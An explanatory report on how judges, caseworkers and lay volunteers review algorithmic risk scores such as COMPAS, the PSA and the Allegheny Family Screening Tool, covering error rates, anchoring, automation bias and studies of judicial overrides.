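# Human review of algorithmic risk scores in high-stakes decisions

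## What is a risk score, and what does it mean to review one?

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to have a particular outcome, such as a new arrest, within a set period. Judges see risk scores when they decide whom to release before trial. Prisons and parole agencies use them to assign programmes and levels of supervision, and child-protection agencies use them to choose which reports of suspected maltreatment to investigate. Agencies that buy or build the scores usually leave the decision to a person, whom they describe as the safeguard against the score's mistakes. The quality of the decision therefore depends on both the formula and the reviewer, meaning anyone who sees the score and can affect the decision. Most of the research comes from criminal courts and child-protection agencies in the United States, so its findings may not apply in places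 with different courts, records and caseloads.

### From recorded facts to a score

A risk assessment instrument is the questionnaire, formula or trained model that produces the score. Three instruments dominate the research.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that US courts and prison systems use to estimate the chance of reoffending and to identify needs such as addiction treatment. Its maker, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), discloses little about the formula. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, reports that outside attempts to reconstruct the formula suggest it is a simple weighted sum.

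The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge and record to estimate how likely that person is to miss a court date or be arrested again while awaiting trial. It produces two scores from 1 to 6 and a flag for violence, which the judge weighs with everything else in the case.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) helps hotline staff in the county around Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, decide whether to screen in a report of suspected child maltreatment, which means sending it for investigation. The tool scores each report from 1 to 20 on the chance that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years.

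Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the project that promotes the PSA, has published the instrument's arithmetic in *How the PSA Works*. According to APPR, staff in most jurisdictions search local databases for the nine facts. Four of them count towards the score for missing court: a charge already pending at the time of the arrest, any earlier conviction, a missed court date in the past two years, and a missed court date before that. Each fact adds points according to how strongly it is associated with the outcome. Staff add up the points and convert the total to the scale from 1 to 6, on which a lower score means a lower risk. They do a separate sum over seven facts, including age, for the new arrest score, and a third over five facts for the violence flag.

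To build the first version of Allegheny County's tool, developers analysed nearly 77,000 past referrals and 800 items of administrative data to find which items best predicted what later happened to the children (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

Mistakes can enter a risk score before any formula runs. In California's prisons, COMPAS depends on a 74-question interview. The prison department acknowledges in the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) that asking the questions in a biased way will produce a biased output.

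The predicted outcome is a recorded event, which may differ from the harm that worries the reviewer. Allegheny County's first model also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but the county dropped that outcome because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. Removal by a judge is closer to that harm, but it still depends on what caseworkers find and how judges interpret it. Yet *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public page, says the score estimates the likelihood of harm to the child rather than the likelihood of removal. Rearrest is a similarly imperfect measure of crime, since many crimes go unreported and the number that police record varies with their resources.

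### From a score to a decision

A threshold is the score at which an agency treats a case as high risk. Allegheny County also sets one for low risk. If a report scores 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, the software presets the decision to "screen in", and the screener sees the label "high-risk protocol" instead of the number, so they cannot tell an 18 from a 20. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the label is "low-risk protocol" and the preset decision is to screen out. Supervisors can override either preset, and the county says they regularly do.

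Statistics alone cannot determine whether a 20%, 35% or 45% chance of reoffending should count as high risk, or whether violent crime should have a lower threshold than theft. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat these as questions of value, because a lower threshold flags more of the people who would reoffend and more of those who would not.

A threshold also doesn't determine what to do with the person. A court system must write a Release Conditions Matrix before it adopts the PSA. This local policy matches scores to conditions of release, but the judge may still depart from it. At sentencing, a judge may also weigh what the offender deserves and whether the punishment will deter others. Two judges who agree that an offender's risk is 35% can therefore disagree about prison without either misreading the score.

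Some rules leave much less room for human judgment. The California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA) uses age, gender and criminal record to predict a felony arrest within three years of release to parole, on a scale from 1 to 5. California's prisons bar anyone who scores 5 from two community reentry programmes.

### How often scores are wrong

Suppose an instrument assesses 1,000 people, of whom 300 will reoffend. The base rate, the share of people assessed who have the outcome, is 30%. Suppose also that the instrument correctly classifies 65% of the people who will reoffend and 65% of those who will not.

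| | Will reoffend | Will not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 195 | 245 | 440 |
| Not flagged | 105 | 455 | 560 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The 245 people the instrument flags who would not reoffend are false positives, and the 105 it does not flag who would reoffend are false negatives. So 56% of the flags are wrong, even though the instrument classifies most people in each column correctly. This happens because of the base rate, since 35% of 700 people is more than 65% of 300. If only 100 of the 1,000 people would reoffend, the same instrument would flag 380 people, and 315 of those flags (83%) would be wrong.

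A flag is still informative, since 44% of the flagged people in the table reoffend, compared with 19% of the others. Changing the threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. A lower threshold might catch 240 of the 300 reoffenders, 45 more than in the table, but wrongly flag 370 of the 700 others, 125 more.

Accuracy, the share of all predictions that turn out correct, doesn't show most of this. It is 65% here, while a rule that called everybody low risk would be 70% accurate but would miss everyone who had the predicted outcome.

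Researchers therefore prefer measures that do not depend on one threshold. Calibration compares predicted probabilities with how often the outcome occurs. If an instrument is well calibrated, about 10% of the people it gives a 10% chance of reoffending will reoffend. An instrument that assigned everyone the base rate would pass this test and still be useless. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well an instrument ranks people. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome received a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

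*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial instruments, including COMPAS and the PSA. The AUC values ran from 0.64 to 0.73, and the paper described the results as typically "good to excellent". These labels are conventional names for ranges of AUC values. In the R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes*, "good" begins at 0.64 and "excellent" at 0.71. The imaginary instrument in the table sorts people into only two categories and has an AUC of 0.65, so it would count as "good" even though most of its flags are wrong.

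Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a wider range for instruments that courts use in sentencing, 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. They add that very few validation studies report calibration, so judges have little published evidence on whether a stated 30% risk is accurate.

### What a reviewer can add

The American psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinical judgment with statistical formulas in the 1950s, gave the classic example of when to depart from a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should disregard the prediction. The broken leg is easy to verify and almost certainly rules out the trip, and such accidents are too rare to have been given a weight in the formula.

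Courts and hotlines do encounter "broken leg" cases, where the score omits a fact that should change the prediction. A defendant may have missed two court dates while in hospital, and the PSA's nine factors include the absences but not the reason. A hotline worker may learn from the caller that the adult under suspicion no longer lives with the child.

Most of what a reviewer notices is less decisive. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the instrument's prediction as *f*(*X*), where *X* is the recorded facts, and the judge's prediction as *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is relevant facts missing from the data and *ε* is noise. Noise here means noticeable cues that have little or no bearing on the outcome, and the effects of things like fatigue. The functions *f* and *g* also differ, because a formula weighs the same facts the same way every time and a judge may not. A review improves on the score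 only if the gain from *U* exceeds the loss from noise and inconsistency.

Their examples show how hard it is to separate *U* from *ε*. They list expressions of remorse under *U* and demeanour under *ε*. A judge who sees a defendant look sorry cannot tell from that case alone whether the look expresses remorse or is just demeanour. Outcomes over many cases could help, but courts never learn what the people they detained would have done if released, a gap researchers call selective labels.

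There is some evidence that the noise is large. Studies of asylum and immigration cases have found extreme differences between judges who were assigned cases at random. A 2018 study of pretrial release decisions by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They trained a model only to imitate the judges, and according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, it did better than the judges at reducing crime. Such a model keeps the judges' usual policy but loses both their private knowledge of each case and their inconsistency from one case to the next. In those courts, the inconsistency seems to have harmed decisions more than the private knowledge helped them. This finding covers only one kind of decision, and it does not show that judges never notice a decisive fact that a model lacks.

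The 440 flagged people in the table also provide a baseline for judging overrides, which are decisions that depart from what the score or its attached rule recommends. A reviewer who cleared 100 of the 440 at random would, on average, be right about 56 of them and wrong about 44. An agency therefore can't show that its reviewers are skilled just by reporting that most of their overrides turned out well, because they would have to be right more than 56% of the time to do better than chance.

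### Forms of review

In the simplest arrangement, one official sees the score and then decides, as a judge does with the PSA. Many agencies put a supervisor above that official. In California, for example, when a parole agent records a violation, an instrument combines the CSRA score with the severity of the violation and recommends a level of response. The agent may choose another level but must name the "stabilizing" or "destabilizing" factors that justify the choice. A unit supervisor or parole administrator can override the agent.

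A team or board can also make the decision. California's parole agents refer some violations to the state's Board of Parole Hearings, and child-protection agencies often discuss difficult cases in meetings.

An appeal comes after the decision, and usually the person scored has to start it. Californians whose unemployment claims fail after a fraud check can appeal to an administrative law judge. Appeals of a CSRA score are more limited, because the prison department cannot change a score that its software has calculated. A prisoner must instead appeal to the county that reported the criminal record. The county may be able to correct a false entry, but that does not help when an entry is true yet misleading.

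These forms can follow one another in a single case, and later reviewers may not see what earlier ones saw. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that once hotline staff have screened a report in, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score, so it cannot influence their view of the family. In some places the law requires human review, and elsewhere agencies choose their own arrangements.

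### Where agencies use scores now

California's June 2026 inventory lists six high-risk systems in use, based on a California Department of Technology survey of 182 state agencies. Three are used in prisons and parole: COMPAS, the CSRA and the system for parole violations. The state university uses two, one to detect cheating in remote exams and one to detect AI-written essays. The sixth is used to detect fraud in unemployment claims. The agencies describe an override, a human check or an appeal for each system.

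A year earlier, the state's agencies had reported no such systems. The rise from zero to six mostly reflects better counting. CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* points out that the prisons had by then used COMPAS for at least a decade, and that the technology department found more systems this time because it met with agencies and questioned them about their answers.

The federal government is now paying to expand the use of predictive models in child protection. The Administration for Children and Families' *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) offered $6 million in ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 for three-year projects. The agency sought models for hotline intake and for flagging high-risk cases during investigations, among other uses. Applicants had to explain how they would set and evaluate thresholds, including "opportunities for clinical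 overrides", which are departures from the thresholds on professional grounds.

Eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation won the grants, and work is due to begin on 30 September 2026. In StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*, Alex Adams, the assistant secretary who leads the agency, describes the projects as "decision support, not decision making". Some of the ten will use models to sort hotline calls, much as Allegheny County does, while others will work on foster placements or cutting caseworkers' paperwork.

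## Do people predict better once they have seen a score?

To test whether reviewers improve on scores, researchers give volunteers short descriptions of real defendants and ask them to predict what each defendant went on to do. They check the predictions against later records and compare the accuracy of people working alone, people who have seen a score, and the score itself. Most of the volunteers are lay people in the United States who do the task online for a few dollars, so the experiments provide limited evidence about judges and caseworkers.

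### People against scores

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each person read 50 short descriptions of defendants arrested in Broward County, Florida, which gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. They predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and learned after every answer whether they had been right. Their predictions were correct 62% of the time, compared with 65% for the COMPAS risk score.

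About 20 people judged each of the 1,000 defendants. Dressel and Farid found that their pooled predictions were right in 67% of cases, which Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) describes as statistically the same as COMPAS. The volunteers had seven facts about each defendant, while COMPAS had 137. Dressel and Farid also matched the accuracy of COMPAS with a formula that used only age and the number of prior convictions. The volunteers may therefore have nearly matched COMPAS more because its other items add little accuracy than because the volunteers were good at predicting.

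The pooled volunteers and COMPAS agreed on 69.2% of the defendants. Each prediction was a yes or no, so exactly one of them was correct for each of the remaining 30.8%. A reviewer who always knew which one to trust would have been correct about 80% of the time, far more often than either alone. Combining human judgment with a score could therefore improve accuracy, provided that people can tell when the score is wrong.

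The comparison matters in legal argument because US courts may exclude expert testimony that only tells jurors what they could work out themselves. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* reports that several commentators have cited Dressel and Farid to argue that instruments are no more accurate than lay people, but it defends expert testimony about risk as helpful.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the original set-up had made the volunteers look more accurate than they would otherwise have been. They repeated the study with 645 people and varied whether the volunteers got feedback, how much they read about each person, and how common reoffending was. They also asked for a probability, and counted anything above 50% as a prediction of reoffending. On the original data, volunteers with feedback were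 right 64% of the time, almost the same as in the original study. Without feedback, accuracy fell only to 62%.

The differences in accuracy were larger when the predicted outcome was rarer. In the Broward County data, 48% of defendants were arrested again, but only 11% were arrested for a violent crime. When Lin and colleagues asked volunteers to predict violent crime, those who were shown the outcomes were right 83% of the time and those who weren't were right 60% of the time, compared with 89% for COMPAS. The researchers had repeatedly told everyone the base rate, but volunteers who never saw outcomes kept overestimating the risk. Those who saw them gradually learned to predict fewer crimes.

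A rule that called nobody dangerous would also have been right 89% of the time, so Lin and colleagues measured how well people and instruments ranked defendants by risk as well. They used records from the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), an instrument that scores ten areas of a person's life, such as criminal history, employment and substance use. Some volunteers read only a person's age, gender and number of past arrests. Others read the age and gender along with a sentence on each of the ten areas.

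With the short description, people ranked defendants about as well as a simple statistical model given the same facts. With the longer one, the model improved, but people made little use of the additional facts and hardly improved. In a group of whom 9% returned to prison, the half that volunteers rated riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, compared with the 50% expected in a half chosen at random. The LSI-R's riskiest half contained 74%, and the model's 80%. In a second group, where 29% had a new arrest, the figures were closer, at 57% for volunteers, 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the model.

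Predicting risk in court seems closer to the harder versions of this task. A judge reads a long file, often to predict an outcome that most defendants will not have, and may never learn what happened. Farid objected in Scientific American that judges and parole boards accumulate a lot of information about people over the years, and that the new study had interpreted the role of feedback too literally. Officials do know things online workers don't, but a judge learns about risk from experience only if he or she finds out what happened to defendants, and mostly judges do not. Even the study's longer descriptions contained only relevant information, whereas a real file includes statements from lawyers and victims that may have no bearing on risk. Lin and colleagues expected such material to make human predictions worse, but did not test this.

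### Predicting with the score in view

Officials consult risk scores when they make decisions. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) used the records of people whom US courts had released to build a model that predicts whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial. Its AUC was 0.67, about the same as that of the instruments courts use. They then asked 554 Mechanical Turk workers to judge 25 defendants each, choosing a probability from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Some workers also saw the model's prediction.

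Green and Chen scored each prediction with the formula 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted probability and *y* is 1 if the defendant violated the terms of release and 0 otherwise. A prediction made with certainty earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and a prediction of 50% earns 0.75 either way. People without the model averaged 0.756, people who saw its predictions averaged 0.786, and the model alone averaged 0.807. At a threshold of 50%, their false positive rates were 17.7%, 14.8% and 10.1%, respectively.

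Seeing the score therefore helped, but departing from it usually did not. The workers matched the model in 41% of their predictions, went higher in 27% and lower in 32%. Over 25 cases each, 64% of the workers did worse than the model and 24% did better, though some of the 24% will have been lucky because 25 cases is a small sample. When Green and Chen asked people how they had used the score, the ten who said they followed it completely had the best average and the nine who said they ignored it had the worst.

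Later in 2019 Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested different ways of presenting a score. They had 1,156 people predict how released defendants would behave and 732 predict whether borrowers would default on a loan. Each person judged 40 cases, and the answers were graded as before. The table gives the average grades for the arrangements that differed most.

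| | Released defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People shown the score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who predicted, saw the score, then predicted again | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| People shown the score, and then the outcome of each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| The score alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| An answer of 30% in every case | 0.781 | 0.806 |

The last row is calculated from the share of bad outcomes in the cases, which was 32.3% for defendants and 26% for loans, rather than taken from an experiment. Someone who ignored every description and always answered 30% would have earned a higher grade than people who read the description and saw the score in its usual form. That answer can't distinguish one defendant from another, so the result shows how much the grade depends on getting the general level of risk right. Without the score, people judging defendants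 did no better than if they had always answered 50%. The score may have helped them partly by giving them a sense of how common the outcome was.

The case for human review depends on people being able to tell good predictions from bad ones, and Green and Chen found no sign that their participants could. Each participant saw a different set of cases, so the model was more accurate for some participants than for others, but those for whom it was more accurate did not rate it more highly. In *Disparate Interactions*, more confident participants made less accurate predictions. In the later experiment, participants who saw the plain score for defendants relied on it less in cases where it was closer to the truth.

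This last test was harsh, because even a perfectly calibrated prediction of 30% looks poor in the three cases out of ten where the person offends. Nobody could reliably pick out those three from the same facts. The finding that people misjudged the model over a whole run of cases is more damaging, although 25 or 40 cases gave them little evidence to judge it by.

### Anchoring, automation bias and distrust

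People's judgments tend to shift towards a number they have already seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. One of Green and Chen's participants described the score as "a jumping off point", which fits anchoring. In *Disparate Interactions*, half of the 156 people who explained their method said they had started from the score and adjusted it.

Using a good score as a starting point is sensible, so bad scores are a better test of anchoring. Researchers altered the COMPAS scores of 40 defendants from Broward County, lowering each by three points for half of the volunteers and raising it by three for the other half, within the limits of the scale. Both groups read the same descriptions, but their own ratings averaged 3.88 out of 10 with the lowered scores and 5.96 with the raised ones. People corrected for part of the distortion, since their average ratings differed by only about two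 points while the scores they saw differed by up to six.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Green and Chen describe how it leads people to miss a system's errors or to follow the system despite evidence against it. Both are forms of over-reliance, or following the score when it is wrong. Anchoring can produce the same result even in someone who checks carefully, because that person still starts from the wrong number. A rule that makes reviewers spend longer on each case might reduce automation bias but not anchoring.

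Distrust leads to under-reliance, which means rejecting the score when it is right. Psychologists have found that people forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* describes a survey that asked people to imagine 100 offenders who were at risk of reoffending, then estimate how many COMPAS would miss and say how many misses would be acceptable. People expected algorithms to make fewer errors than they do, and were willing to accept fewer still. Someone with those expectations is likely to be disappointed by a score even when it performs as well as its developers claim.

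The same person can rely too heavily on a score in one case and too little in the next, and Green and Chen found that the difference was related to race. When the model's prediction was higher than people's unaided estimate, seeing it moved their predictions 68% of the way towards the model's for Black defendants and 54% of the way for white defendants. People also predicted a higher risk than the model did in 30% of cases with Black defendants and 22% of cases with white defendants.

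Green and Chen traced much of this to double counting. People raised their predictions for defendants with more arrests, convictions and missed court dates. The model had already included these facts, which are more common in the records of Black defendants. Once the researchers accounted for them, a defendant's race had no significant relationship with how far people departed from the model. Race was still directly associated with how much a high score raised people's predictions. A judge who sees a high score and then raises the estimate because of a long record could make the same error without considering race.

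### Estimating risk and weighing it

All of these experiments measure how well people predict, but a judge also has to balance the risk against the defendant's liberty. Defenders of risk scores often assume that a score affects only the official's estimate of the risk, not how the official balances it against other concerns.

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested with 2,140 lay participants whether seeing a risk score changes how much weight people give to risk, as well as how high they think the risk is. Suppose two officials both put a defendant's risk at 40%, but only one has seen a score. If the official who saw the score is more likely to order detention, the score has changed how much weight risk receives. Green and Chen looked for this difference by examining how often participants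 detained a defendant, or refused a loan, at a given level of perceived risk.

In the experiments, seeing a score changed how people responded to risk, both when deciding whether to detain defendants and when granting government loans for home improvements. People who saw a defendant's score responded more strongly to increases in their own estimate of the risk, and the racial disparity in detention grew by 1.9%. In the data Green and Chen used in 2019, 33.1% of released Black defendants and 25.6% of released white defendants violated the terms of release, so responding more strongly to recorded risk will tend to widen the gap in detention. The loans are meant partly to help applicants with low incomes, but seeing a score made people more cautious at every level of perceived risk, and the aid they granted fell by 8.3%.

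The 1.9% effect is small, but the larger concern is that the predictions also became more accurate, so an agency that measured only accuracy would have recorded an improvement. Whether refusing more loans is a mistake depends on whether the earlier balance was right, which an experiment can't settle. Green and Chen object that a score could shift public policy in this way without anyone choosing or debating the change.

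Earlier experiments had found signs of the effect but had not isolated it. In one that Green and Chen cite, 83 law students passed simulated sentences, and seeing a score led them to give a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. In another, 340 judges became more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one after seeing a risk assessment. Neither experiment recorded the participants' own risk estimates, so the score may have changed those estimates, their priorities or both.

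### Changing how people see the score

In Green and Chen's comparison of arrangements, people predicted best when they were asked to commit to a prediction before seeing the score. The improvement over simply showing the score was small, from 0.774 to 0.782 for defendants and from 0.802 to 0.813 for loans. Revising their predictions after seeing the score accounted for only part of it. These participants' first predictions were already better than those of people who never saw a score (0.772 against 0.750 for defendants), apparently because they had learned from the scores on earlier cases.

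Predicting before seeing the score also reduced the racial difference in how far people departed from the score, from 2.3 percentage points to 0.6. The racial difference in how much high scores raised people's predictions fell even more, by over 80%, but that comparison is less reliable because Green and Chen used different baselines. They compared the final predictions of people who predicted first with each person's own initial estimate, and everyone else's with the average estimate of people who saw no score. Any bias already in a person's initial estimate is therefore not counted as part of the score's influence.

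People who predicted first also did not learn when to trust the score. In both settings, they rated the model as less accurate when it had been more accurate. Across all the arrangements, average performance rose with the share of predictions that matched the model's. The gains seem to have come from people following a fairly good score more often, with little sign that they had become better at spotting its errors.

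Green and Chen also tried filling in the model's prediction as a preset answer that people could change, much as Allegheny County's software presets some screening decisions. The preset made no significant difference compared with only displaying the prediction. However, participants could change the preset with a click, while a hotline worker may need a supervisor's agreement.

Explanations are a popular remedy because, in theory, a reviewer who knows why a score is high can judge whether the reason holds. Green and Chen listed the facts that had pushed each prediction up or down, partly to prevent double counting. Accuracy did not improve, and the racial differences remained. In the loan task, people given explanations relied more on the model when its predictions were better, which happened in no other arrangement. In the task about defendants, people given explanations relied more on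 the model when its predictions were worse.

Lin and colleagues found that feedback helped, sometimes a great deal, while Green and Chen found that it erased nearly all the benefit of seeing the score when people made predictions about defendants. The way each team graded the answers probably explains much of the difference. An outcome either happens or does not, and after seeing the first one, Green and Chen's participants moved towards answers of 0% and 100%. The share who matched the model fell from 43% on the first defendant to an average of 26% on the rest. Green and Chen's formula heavily penalised extreme answers that were wrong. Lin and colleagues mainly measured whether a prediction fell on the correct side of 50%, so moving from 60% to 100% did not change the grade. Lin and colleagues' volunteers also had more room to improve, because they had been overestimating rare outcomes and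 had no score to guide them. A court that wanted to give judges feedback might do better to report what happened to all the defendants a judge rated as high risk, as Lin and colleagues suggest, than to report cases one at a time.

Written warnings appear to have even less effect. The Wisconsin Supreme Court requires that courts receiving COMPAS scores also receive a notice of the tool's limitations. In an experiment with 225 online workers, those who saw the score with a warning about possible racial disparities were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 51.0% for those who saw the score alone and 54.2% for those who saw neither. None of the differences was statistically significant.

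Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried a more specific kind of warning. They asked 48 lay people in the United States to grant or deny parole to candidates with profiles adapted from COMPAS data. Each person made 8 decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation labelled as coming from an AI, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart that supposedly showed how biased the AI was. The researchers used no real AI, but set the recommendations to be right exactly half the time and generated the charts with random numbers.

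Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout, but the gap between each person's accuracy for Black and white candidates narrowed. The gap averaged 26.6 percentage points for people alone, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the charts. Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer.

The unequal number of decisions is a serious problem for that conclusion. Daish and colleagues measured the size of each person's gap regardless of direction, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. Someone who was right 60% of the time for both groups would show an average gap of about 27 percentage points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32, which is close to the pattern in the results. They report that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant effect from the difference in numbers, but the experiment would be far more convincing with the same number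 of decisions in each part.

Small samples may also have distorted the finding that the share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% to 63%. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so denying parole at random would be right half the time. The 45% is below that, which is odd because the same people were right in 60% of all their decisions. One possible reason is that a person who denied parole only once, and wrongly, would count as 0% correct. The charts also made the system harder to use, lowering its average usability rating from 72.8 to 65.2.

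### From online workers to officials

The most important limitation of these experiments is that they give participants little information that the score lacks. Participants in Green and Chen (2019) saw only the facts that the model used and, for defendants, race and gender. "Broken leg" cases, in which a person knows a decisive fact that the model doesn't use, therefore could not occur. The experiments are good evidence that people rarely improve on a score by reconsidering the same facts, but they cannot show whether an official with additional facts would do better.

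Selective labels also affect the pretrial experiments, because their cases include only released defendants. An instrument's lead over human reviewers might be larger or smaller among detained defendants.

Judges may also respond to scores differently from experimental participants. In Green and Chen's second experiment, a bad prediction cost a participant at most five cents. A judge's mistake can put someone in jail for months or lead to a new victim, and that pressure could make a judge more careful or just more defensive. Green and Chen acknowledge that specialised knowledge and professional identity shape how officials respond to scores, and that some judges resist scores because they dislike the idea of a tool replacing or monitoring them.

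Expertise does not seem to remove the underlying biases, though. In a 2006 experiment by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number chose eight months on average, compared with five for those who rolled a low number. Green and Chen cite research in which financial professionals were more prone than lay people to some effects of how a choice is framed. They also cite evidence that experts use algorithmic forecasts less effectively than lay people do.

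Green and Chen defend using lay participants mainly on practical grounds. Records of officials at work are better evidence, but they become available only after a system has been in use for years and may already have harmed the people it scored. An experiment with online workers takes a few weeks and can reveal a badly designed display before an agency adopts it.

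## When judges override a score, does the decision improve?

Unlike the volunteers in most experiments, judges often know something about a defendant that the score leaves out. A judge's override could therefore correct an error in the score, but it could also replace a correct prediction with a wrong decision. It is hard to tell from court records which happens more often.

### Counting good and bad overrides

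Suppose a score is right in 650 of 1,000 cases and judges override it in 200. Each decision is a yes or no, so an override is right only when the score was wrong. If 80 of the 200 overridden scores were wrong, the judges fix 80 errors and make 120 new ones, which leaves 610 correct decisions. If 120 were wrong, they fix 120 errors and make 80, which raises the total to 690. Overriding increases the number of correct decisions only if the judges are right in more than 100 of the 200 cases.

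Judges can therefore have some skill at spotting errors and still make decisions worse overall. The score is wrong in 35% of cases, so judges who overrode it in 200 cases chosen at random would correct about 70 errors. Judges who corrected 80 would be doing better than chance, but they would also override 120 correct scores, leaving 40 fewer correct decisions than if they had followed the score every time.

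The odds that an override improves accuracy also depend on whether the judge is releasing or detaining someone. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, most of the high-risk flags were wrong, so releasing flagged people at random would raise accuracy. Detaining unflagged people at random would lower it.

This arithmetic treats every error as equally bad, which few people would agree with. Suppose all 200 overrides release people whom the score flagged, and 120 of them do not reoffend while 80 do. Accuracy goes up, but someone who thinks missing a reoffender is twice as bad as detaining a harmless person would weigh a gain of 120 against a loss of 160 and prefer the score. If instead 80 did not reoffend and 120 did, accuracy would go down, but someone who thinks needless detention is twice as bad as missing a reoffender would weigh a gain of 160 against a loss of 120 and prefer the overrides.

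### Outcomes that nobody sees

These numbers are difficult to fill in for real courts because records show whether someone missed court or was arrested after the decision only if the judge released them. This is known as the selective labels problem. The records can be used to check a judge's decision to release someone whom the score flagged, but they can't prove that a judge was wrong to detain someone whom the score rated as low risk.

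A simple fix is to assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi object that judges may detain people because of facts that are not in the data. If judges are good at noticing such facts, the people they detain are more dangerous than their scores suggest, and this assumption makes the judges look worse than they are.

Estimates of how many judges do worse than an algorithm depend heavily on what detained defendants would have done if released, which can't be observed. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated this share for bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. It ranged from 0% to 98% when they tried the two extreme assumptions, that every detained defendant would have broken the rules if released or that none would have.

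Comparing strict and lenient judges can narrow this range. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, both kinds of judge receive similar defendants. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 out of 100 defendants, of whom 10 miss court or are arrested, and a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100, of whom 18 do. If the lenient judge would have released everyone the strict judge did, the additional 20 people account for eight of the failures, a rate of 40%. The risk for the ten people whom the lenient judge also detains remains unknown.

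Kleinberg and colleagues used this approach in their 2018 study and tried a range of assumptions about the defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that letting the study's model choose whom to release could have reduced either crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%.

The judges in that study had particular trouble with the riskiest defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as people with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk, not only the next riskiest. Judges also seemed to give the current charge too much weight, since they often released high-risk people facing minor charges and treated low-risk people facing serious charges as dangerous.

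These results suggest that a good model could improve on judges' unaided predictions. In the simulation, however, the model's output determines the decision. In most courts the judge sees a score and can ignore it, so researchers need to test that arrangement separately.

### Whose overrides help

Before each bail decision, the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The report included facts the formula ignored, including where the defendant lived and a detailed description of the charges. Court staff could also recommend an override with a supervisor's approval, and did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention.

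A judge may override a recommendation simply because they want to release more people than the tool's designers did. To separate that preference from skill at prediction, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, they estimated what the misconduct rate would have been if the court had released the 80 with the lowest scores. They subtracted this estimate from the judge's rate, so a positive difference meant that the judge had chosen less well than the algorithm.

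The comparison requires estimating outcomes for people whom the judge detained but the algorithm would have released. Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had released different shares of the defendants below a given score, then extended the trend in outcomes to a hypothetical judge who released everyone. This assumes the trend continues beyond the data, but they found similar results when they fitted the trend in several ways and when they used a more cautious method that only set upper and lower limits.

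On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides no better than random. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the version later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

The better judges overrode the algorithm no more often than the others, and did so for similar defendants and at similar scores. The two groups also had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Their better decisions seem to come from how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the recorded facts. The better judges outperformed the model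 that imitated them, which suggests that their additional knowledge helped. The weaker judges did worse than their model, so what they added to the recorded facts was mostly noise.

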